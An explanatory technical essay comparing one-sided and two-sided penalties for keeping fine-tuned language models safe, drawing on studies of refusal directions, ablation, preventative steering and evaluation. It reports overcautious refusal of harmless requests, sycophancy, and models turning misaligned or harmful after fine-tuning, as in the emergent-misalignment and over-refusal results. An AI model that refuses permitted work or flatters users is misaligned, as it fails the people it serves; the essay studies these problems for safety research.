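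Ordinary fine-tuning moved all five of the chosen layers in Qwen2.5-7B away from refusal, by 7.08 on average. The mixed signs that led Zhu and colleagues to choose the square came from Qwen2.5-3B, where the displacements in the seven layers first chosen were 0.23, 0.69, −0.67, 0.28, −0.03, −1.00 and 0.40. These nearly cancel, averaging −0.013, while their squares average 0.315. A squared hinge on each layer would also avoid the cancellation, because it would count only the three negative values, and it would average 0.206. The mixed signs are a good reason to penalize each layer separately, but they don't show that the penalty has to be two-sided.

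The table gives the results for the final choice of layers.

| Measure | 7B: original | 7B: fine-tuned | 7B: with penalty | 3B: original | 3B: fine-tuned | 3B: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| Safety questions | 79.5% | 76.5% | 79.4% | 69.1% | 57.9% | 69.6% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
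| Competition math, 2024 | 10.4% | 10.8% | 15.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 3.8% |

The penalty brought harmful answers back to about their original rate. Science scores ended 2.0 points below the original model's at 7B and 3.8 points below at 3B. Each score comes from one run on 448 questions and has a standard error of about 2 points, so the losses could be due to chance.

The harmfulness rate also doesn't show how the two models became safer. After training with the penalty, the 7B model wrote out its reasoning on 18% of harmful prompts, compared with 60% without the penalty. When it did reason, its answers were harmful about as often as before. The 3B model reasoned on every harmful prompt. Its refusal rate recovered, but 181 of the 270 responses counted as refusals were repetitive loops, and 56 of those loops contained some harmful material.

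Zhu and colleagues did not try a one-sided version. Their ablations, including those in the appendix, vary only the layers and the weight.

### Displacement compensation

When the penalty covered only layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model, 18.67% of its answers were still harmful, and the displacement in later layers averaged −3.01, compared with −2.81 without the penalty. Zhu and colleagues call this displacement compensation. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and LoRA changes the weights of every layer, so later layers can shift the total after the last layer where the penalty measures it.

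Narrowing the penalty to layers 20 and 21 made the problem worse. The average size of the displacement in the next five layers grew 2.8 times, and accuracy on the safety questions fell to 46.0%. Harmful answers returned to 10.0% only when the penalty covered fourteen layers, 19 to 32. Even then, layer 33 moved 4.74 toward refusal, compared with 2.60 away from it without a penalty.

In the 7B model, penalizing layers 15 to 19 was enough to reduce the average displacement in the following five layers from −15.91 to −0.09. Adding four layers to the penalty raised harmful answers from 11.33% to 19.33%, and the displacement in the next layer grew from −2.66 to −5.90. In three of the four added layers, fine-tuning had changed activations more on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise against extending the penalty to such layers, though this advice rests on one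 training run.

### Removing a direction during training

In concept ablation fine-tuning, the gradient that flows back through the ablation has no component along the ablated direction, so training gets no signal to move the activations either way along it.

Removing an internal direction during training can reduce misalignment without preventing the model from learning its narrow task. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites earlier work by Casademunt and colleagues in which this method cut the misalignment caused by insecure code about tenfold in one model and sixfold in another. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA while removing a single direction associated with misaligned answers. Among the coherent answers in ordinary prose, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random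 direction instead. Two more pairs of runs gave similar results. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of cases, compared with 10.4% with the random direction.

A broader ablation reduced misalignment more but also blocked the narrow behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) identified a small group of directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training, by comparing the model's activations when it read the same answer after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. Removing these directions while the model trained on harmful advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. The score for following the narrow training data also fell, from 0.902 to 0.000, possibly because the model needs the removed directions to play a bad adviser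 at all. Nadaf cautions that both scores come from the same ratings of alignment, so a general rise in those ratings would lower both. A model trained on harmless data kept its narrow behavior in full under the same ablation.

The effect depends on where and when the directions are removed. When Nadaf removed the same directions from the gradients of the weights instead of from the activations, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the edit. Removing them from the activations only after training eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. This is probably because later layers cannot use a direction that is missing from the activations during training, so training has to fit the data without it, whereas editing the gradients leaves the direction available to them. However, the two kinds of training run also updated different sets of weights.

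How well ablation protects may also depend on the model's starting projection. In the earlier example, where ordinary text had an average projection of −4, ablation would move it 4 units toward the trait during training. This would supply some of the shift needed to fit harmful data, much as preventative steering does. If ordinary activations already lie at 0, ablation supplies nothing. Ablation could therefore protect well against one trait and poorly against another, even with equally accurate directions. This is an inference from the geometry that these experiments don't test.

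### Supplying the unwanted vector

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, applied preventative steering to Qwen2.5-7B while training the model on malicious answers. The steering vector was the average difference in activations between "evil" and good answers. The gradient pushed the activations toward evil without steering, but away from it when the steering strength was 1.5.

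The results agree with the example at the start of this section in several ways. The steered model ended with a lower projection onto the evil vector than the original model had, just as x ends below its starting value when s is larger than a. Steering also made already malicious models less malicious. A weak vector lowered the loss on the malicious data and a strong one raised it, and the loss was near its lowest where the gradient along the vector was about zero. In the example with a = 2, the loss before training is ½(s − 2)², which is lowest at s = 2, where the gradient is zero and so training does not move x. In the experiments, protection continued to improve beyond the strength at which the loss was lowest.

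This also means that preventative steering has no built-in stopping point. The strength that suits one dataset will push the trait below its starting level on a dataset that contains less of it. That may be harmless for malice but could be a problem for a trait like agreeableness, where too little is also a fault. In early tests, the method caused little or no loss of general knowledge, although Kaczér and colleagues found that it disrupted reinforcement learning.

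Subtracting the vector during training can strengthen a trait, even though subtracting it in a finished model reduces the trait. Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen models away from the misaligned direction while training all of their weights on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in the 7B model and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32B model, averaged over three runs each. Random vectors of the same length did not raise the rate. The increase probably occurs because the weights have to make up for what the edit takes away, as described in the last row of the first table.

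Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction can be counterproductive when the training data are openly harmful. Their experiment supports this only for subtracting a fixed vector, because they did not remove the projection onto the direction. Nadaf removed the projection when training on openly harmful advice, and misalignment disappeared. Subtracting a vector and removing the projection are different edits, so evidence against one does not count against the other, although the two experiments also differ in model size and in how many weights were trained.

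### Forcing the sign of the gradient

Grant and colleagues came closest to comparing one-sided and two-sided constraints when they edited the gradient of the activations directly. Here c is the gradient's component along the evil vector. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive c lowers the trait and a negative c raises it. The table gives the average evil score, from 0 to 100, after one pass through the data.

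| Edit to c | Malicious data | Normal data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 0 |
| Set to zero | 78 | 0 |
| Always positive | 9 | 0 |
| Always negative | 93.8 | 60 |

Setting c to zero is a two-sided rule because it blocks movement both toward and away from the trait. It gave no protection. Making c always positive is an unbounded push, and it protected the model well by this measure. But the model's answers became less coherent during training until coherence reached 0, so this defense is not usable.

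A one-sided rule would replace c with max(c, 0), which blocks only the push toward the trait. Grant and colleagues did not test this rule. On malicious data c is mostly negative before training, so the rule would at first have almost the same effect as setting c to zero, and it would probably fail too. If so, a one-sided limit on the gradient is not enough to prevent the model from acquiring a trait, because the model can acquire it in other ways.

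### Which direction to penalize

Penalizing the wrong direction leaves part of the problem in place. *The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) proves this for a linear model that has to ignore certain changes in its input. If the penalized direction has a cosine similarity of c with the direction that matters, a fraction 1 − c² of the original movement along the direction that matters remains, however heavy the penalty. That is 19% at a similarity of 0.9 and 75% at 0.5. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, but it suggests how quickly protection weakens as the penalized direction becomes less accurate.

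Two reasonable methods of finding a direction can give substantially different results. Drake and Eberstadt compared a direction taken from a model's misaligned answers with one built without any training that causes misalignment, and found a similarity of 0.35 to 0.55. After a model had been trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction taken from its own answers cut misalignment from about 21% to 10%, while removing the independently built direction did not reduce it.

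Some directions also protect against more traits than others. Grant and colleagues found that steering with the evil vector gave some protection against sycophancy as well, while the sycophancy vector barely protected against evil. With malicious data, the evil score was 90.8 without steering, 81.2 with the sycophancy vector and 42.6 with the evil vector. The researchers could predict this difference before training by checking whether each vector turned the gradient away from the trait, which takes much less compute than a full training run.

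The results also depend on how the developer computes the direction and on the form of the penalty. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested both on an image classifier that had to tell land birds from water birds. Every land bird in the training data appeared on land and every water bird on water, so the classifier could learn the backgrounds instead of the birds. Without a penalty, its accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 51.6%. Several penalties on its use of the background direction raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. A direction computed as a difference of averages worked better than directions taken from trained detectors. Some forms of the penalty stopped the classifier from using the background, while others stopped it from representing the background at all. All of these penalties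 were squared, so the comparison doesn't show how one-sided penalties would perform.

The best direction can also change during training. When Fel and colleagues kept the penalized direction fixed, the classifier began to represent the background along a different one. This resembles displacement compensation, except that the information moves within a layer instead of to a later layer. They dealt with this by recomputing the direction, usually every 100 steps. Ablation has a similar weakness. One method removed every difference between the average activations for land and water backgrounds at a middle layer, but a more flexible detector could still identify the background there. Within two layers, simple detectors could identify it again.

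Zhu and colleagues computed their safety directions once, from the original model. A displacement near zero therefore shows that the model has stopped moving along those directions, but it may still have changed how it represents refusal.

### A hinge against a square

None of this work compares a one-sided and a two-sided penalty on the same direction. A direct test would train a model with each of these penalties, using the same directions, layers, weight and data:

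Square: (γ / |M|) Σ d_ℓ²

Squared hinge: (γ / |M|) Σ max(−d_ℓ, 0)²

The penalty has a minus sign because a positive displacement means movement toward refusal. The two penalties have identical gradients when a layer moves away from refusal, so any difference in the results would come from how they treat movement toward it.

The test is more informative in some models than in others. In Qwen2.5-7B, every chosen layer moved away from refusal, so the two penalties should give similar results. They should differ more in the 3B model, where layers moved in both directions. Gemma 3 4B would be the best test of whether a squared penalty holds back an improvement, because it gave fewer harmful answers during ordinary fine-tuning, but Zhu and colleagues never applied their penalty to it.

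The hinge and squared penalties both measure displacement on reasoning examples, but the goal is to prevent displacement on harmful prompts, where its sign may differ. If a layer moves toward refusal on mathematics problems but away from it on harmful requests, the hinge penalty does nothing, while the squared penalty still resists the change in the weights. The test should therefore record displacement on both kinds of text.

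It should also check which sign of displacement goes with harm. Zhu and colleagues report a correlation of +0.475 in the 3B model between a prompt's displacement and the change in its harmfulness score, which they interpret as more harm where activations moved away from refusal. Positive displacement means movement toward refusal, so their interpretation is correct only if they calculated the change as the old score minus the new one. They don't state the order. If they calculated it as the new score minus the old one, the hinge above would leave the more harmful side unpenalized.

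Comparing the penalties would require more than one run of each. When Zhu and colleagues varied the weight from 0.01 to 5 in the 3B model, the rates of harmful answers were 7.7%, 10.3%, 18.0%, 10.0%, 9.3% and 13.3%, with no clear trend. If most of that variation is due to chance, individual runs have a standard deviation of nearly 4 points. With five runs of each penalty, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so only a gap of roughly 5 points or more would be easy to distinguish from chance. The ten runs would take about 4 GPU-hours each on the hardware Zhu's team used, or about 40 in total.

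## Checking for overcorrection, lost capability and unstable training

A falling rate of harmful answers may mean that a model has improved, but the model may also be refusing too much or have lost the ability to answer. That one score can't separate these cases, so it can't settle whether a one-sided or a two-sided constraint worked better. A fuller test has six steps:

1. Log the signed change in the measured quantity, even if the penalty uses only its square.
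2. Plot the change for each prompt and each category of prompt, not only the average.
3. Measure the unwanted behavior and its opposite, such as harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests.
4. Measure the skill that the training targets, along with several that it doesn't.
5. Repeat each run with several random seeds and penalty weights.
6. Compare the methods at settings where they reach the same task score.

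### Changes that cancel out

If a model gives harmful answers to 30 of 300 test prompts both before and after training, its behavior may be unchanged, or 20 answers may have become safe while 20 others became harmful. Counting the changes in each direction distinguishes these cases and also shows how far to trust a small net change. If 25 answers become harmful and 15 become safe, the number of harmful answers rises by 10, but the standard error of that change is about √40, or 6.3, so chance could explain it.

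Average changes in safety can hide large differences between models. Yoshida and colleagues collected 213 fine-tuned models and scored each in 13 categories of harmful request. In many categories, fine-tuning made the models riskier on average, with relatively large increases for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud among those based on Qwen3-14B. But on requests that infringe copyright, models from both families studied became safer on average. In many categories, the standard deviation of the shifts was larger than the average shift. If the shifts follow a bell curve, at least 16% of the models in such a category shifted in the opposite direction from the average.

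Their test has 1,523 prompts, including 133 about fraud and 110 about copyright. If a model's fraud score rose by 0.60 and its copyright score fell by 0.60, both changes would count as substantial on their scale. But the average over all prompts would rise by only 0.009, far below the 0.08 they require before calling a model changed. A hinge or squared penalty on that average would have little effect. A separate hinge penalty for each category would oppose the rise in fraud without opposing the improvement in copyright.

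Small categories make this harder. Only 20 of the prompts concern politics and elections, so one answer changing from refusal (a score of 1) to full compliance (5) raises that category's average score by 0.20. The same change in the violence category, which has 327 prompts, raises the average by 0.01. A developer who wants to set a limit on a small category should first write more prompts for it. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, uses several safety benchmarks in its evaluation protocol because a single one is an unreliable summary.

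### Refusing harmless requests

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts that get an unsafe answer. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, a benchmark with harmless prompts that look dangerous on the surface:

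| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the toxic ones. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. However, *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites earlier work that found a correlation of 0.89 between safety scores and over-refusal in 32 frontier systems. The two results come from different models and tests, and both compare finished models, so neither can be used to predict how one model will change as its safety penalty grows. Developers therefore need to measure both over-refusal and unsafe answers in each training run. They also need more than one judge to assess harm. When Al Hasan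 and Biswas had two language models grade the responses, the two largely agreed about over-refusal but often disagreed about harm.

Recent commercial models rarely refuse harmless requests in tests like these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results from September for prompts in seven languages. Anthropic tested each model through its programming interface (API), first without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and then with the system prompt from its claude.ai website.

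| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests, API | Same, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

With the system prompt, every model responded more safely to harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones. Without it, Fable 5.1 had the best score for over-refusal and the worst for harmful requests. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to requests about illegal substances, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then supply related practical detail.

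A model can also get worse in both directions at once. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the rate of safe responses to harmful requests through the API fell from 97.71% for the previous model, Sonnet 4.6, to 96.65%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.40% to 0.59%. Sonnet 5 sometimes gave specific doses when offering advice on safer drug use, and it was sometimes too cautious about explosives, even on questions about safety procedures and regulation. Raising its overall refusal rate would reduce the drug problem but make the explosives problem worse.

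Rates this close to zero leave little room to detect further improvement. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found the classic over-refusal benchmarks close to saturated for six production models in August 2026. A graded set of prompts is more informative. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels of harm from safe educational questions to clearly harmful demands. A developer can plot the refusal rate at each level before and after training. If the model has become better at telling the levels apart, refusals rise at the harmful end and stay low at the safe end. If it has overcorrected, they rise at the safe end too.

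The usual tests miss some unnecessary refusals. *Blind Refusal* studies requests for help getting around rules that are unjust or absurd, or that come from an illegitimate authority. These requests involve breaking a rule, so benchmarks of harmless prompts leave them out.

An over-refusal test also needs control prompts that a model should refuse, because otherwise a model that answers everything gets a perfect score. *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark for biological research, includes 15 of these. That is enough to detect a model with no safeguards but too few to measure a low failure rate. A model that refuses all 15 could still fail to refuse up to 18% of such prompts, at 95% confidence.

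Testing a model without its filters misses the refusals those filters cause. Anthropic measured an over-refusal rate of 0.01% for Claude Fable 5 through the API with the filters off. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the released system routed about 8% of the tasks in the firm's general benchmark, mostly science questions, to a weaker model. Changing a training penalty would not fix this rerouting, so a developer should test the model with and without its filters before adjusting the penalty.

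### Flattery and needless disagreement

Training against sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, can also go too far, though the evidence for this is thinner. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Both changes appeared in the same release, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other.

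A test that counts only agreement with false claims can't detect this kind of overcorrection, because a model that disputes everything gets a perfect score. A better test includes each question twice, once with the user proposing a wrong answer and once with the right one. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model accepts 40 wrong answers and disputes 2 right ones before training, then accepts 10 wrong answers and disputes 25 right ones afterward. Its sycophancy score has improved by three-quarters, but its total errors have fallen only from 42 to 35.

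Questions of taste have no right answer to check against, but a developer can test for flattery by having the model rate the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. A higher rating when the essay is presented as the user's suggests flattery, and a lower one suggests overcorrection. The ideal difference is zero, so a two-sided constraint suits this measure.

The results should be broken down by subject. Anthropic studied how sycophancy varied by topic when people asked Claude for personal guidance. Health, careers, relationships and personal finance made up 76% of these conversations, so a test of only factual questions would miss much of what users ask about.

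### Damage or a real change

Fine-tuning can also damage a model generally, and the damage may look like a change in safety. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) describes a model that became less safe in Korean after training on ordinary instructions, as measured by a guard model, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Its score on the training task also fell, from 6.32 to 5.89, so general damage might have explained the change. Three further tests suggest that it doesn't:

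- With only a quarter of the weight change applied, the unsafe rate still rose by 4.0 percentage points, with no detectable fall in the task score.
- Two random weight changes of the same size as the full update moved the unsafe rate by +0.3 and −0.3 points, whereas the real one raised it by 14.1.
- When the researchers trained Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model, to summarize news, its summaries improved and its unsafe rate still rose by 4.5 points.

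The same tests apply to a fall in the rate of harmful answers. If a random change of equal size lowers the rate just as much, the model has probably lost ability. If applying a quarter of the update lowers the rate and leaves other skills intact, a real improvement is more likely.

Fine-tuning can also improve unrelated skills. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a paper on choosing fine-tuning data, compares four settings. In three, fine-tuning harmed other behavior. For example, training on medical questions raised medical accuracy but lowered truthfulness, whichever standard method was used to choose the data. In the fourth, training on emotional-support conversations improved general knowledge and school mathematics. A one-sided minimum on such skills would protect them without blocking gains.

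### Gains that later training reverses

A real improvement may still not last. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained some small models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, and others on misaligned answers and then on harmless ones. Both groups quickly returned to about where they had started, however long the first stage had lasted. The results are averages over three random seeds.

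Their theory explains this with a "rebound force". In its simplest form, rewritten for the rate m of the unwanted behavior, the force is

(1 − m)C_good − m C_bad

A positive force pushes m up. C_good and C_bad measure how narrow the model's good and bad responses are, from near 0 when it spreads its probability over many possible tokens to 1 when it always picks the same one. With both at 0.5, the force is +0.40 when m is 10% and −0.40 when m is 90%. Raising C_good to 0.9 nearly doubles the force at 10%, to +0.76. The later training data adds its own push, and the theory multiplies the sum of the two by m(1 − m), so m changes more slowly near 0% and 100%.

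Huang and colleagues tested how narrow training data affects safety by training models on four safety datasets, ranging from a fixed refusal template to responses in varied styles. Models trained on narrower data reached lower safety scores. They also lost safety faster than other models starting from the same score, even when the second stage of training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

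This matters for a gain that a one-sided constraint has allowed. Suppose m falls from 10% to 2% during one round of training. A hinge with its reference value still at 10% will do nothing if the next round raises m back to 10%. A two-sided penalty around 10% would have resisted the original gain. To keep the gain, the developer can lower the hinge's reference to, say, 4% before training continues. The developer should first use other tests to rule out overcorrection and lost ability, because the lower reference would preserve those too. This remedy is an inference, because Huang and colleagues didn't test any constraints and all their experiments used supervised fine-tuning on limited data.

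The rebound also affects how to test a repaired model. Huang and colleagues compared models that had returned to about the same score and found that those previously trained for longer on misaligned answers relearned them faster, so two models with equal scores can differ in how easily they go wrong again. A developer can check for this difference by fine-tuning copies of both models on the same small dataset and recording m every few steps.

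### Warning signs during training

Some problems are visible before training ends.

| Sign | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The cost swings above and below its limit | The multiplier reacts too strongly or too late | Lower its step size or add a proportional term |
| The multiplier keeps growing | The model can't meet the limit, or the cost score raises false alarms | Check some flagged answers by hand, then loosen the limit if necessary |
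| The measured quantity is flat but behavior gets worse | Opposite changes cancel out, or the behavior has moved to layers or prompts that nobody measures | Test behavior directly, on new prompts and by category |
| Text becomes repetitive or incoherent | An unbounded push has gone too far | Return to an earlier checkpoint and add a stopping threshold |
| The task score stops improving | The penalty opposes changes that the task needs | Lower the weight, or try a hinge or a tolerance band |
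| The model refuses more harmless requests | The safety penalty has no counterweight | Add a one-sided limit on those refusals |

A growing multiplier is a problem only if it never settles. The developer can check whether the model is able to meet the limit by training a copy only to reduce the unwanted behavior, without the task objective. If that copy still exceeds the limit, a larger multiplier won't help.

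If learning stalls, it helps to repeat the run without the penalty. If the task score still stalls, the penalty isn't the cause. If it doesn't, the signed log from the first step shows which side of the penalty is active. A two-sided penalty that pushes the model back toward the unwanted behavior most of the time is a good candidate for replacement with a one-sided hinge.

### Judging between two runs

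This table uses invented figures to compare a one-sided and a two-sided penalty on harmful answers while a model learns mathematics. Each result after training is an average over five seeds, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point, or 2 points for the smaller set of fraud requests.

| Measure (invented figures) | Before training | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 62% | 62% |
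| Harmful requests answered | 10% | 4% | 9% |
| Fraud requests answered | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 11% | 3% |
| General knowledge | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| Incoherent answers | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The table compares a one-sided penalty with a weight of 0.5 to a two-sided penalty with a weight of 0.2 because their mathematics scores match. At a weight of 0.5, the two-sided run reached only 58% in mathematics. Comparing both penalties at 0.5 would isolate the effect of the second side, but the two-sided penalty could then look safer only because the model had learned less. The *SAFE-DRIFT* method has a similar tradeoff, with some loss of medical accuracy but much smaller losses elsewhere.

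The difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the gaps of 5 points in harmful answers and 8 points in refusals are clear. The 3-point gap in fraud has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so it could be chance, and more fraud prompts are needed to tell.

Which run is better depends on who will use the model. If 1% of 10,000 requests were harmful, the one-sided model would answer 4 harmful requests and refuse 1,089 harmless ones, while the two-sided model would answer 9 and refuse 297. The one-sided model would therefore refuse about 158 more harmless requests than the two-sided model for each harmful answer it avoided. If 10% of the requests were harmful, it would refuse about 14 more.

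The developer could instead train a third model, keeping the one-sided penalty on harmful answers and adding a hinge penalty that applies when refusals of harmless requests exceed 3%. If harmful answers stayed near 4%, the two-sided penalty would no longer have a clear advantage. If they rose back to 9%, most of the one-sided model's apparent gain in safety came from refusing too much.
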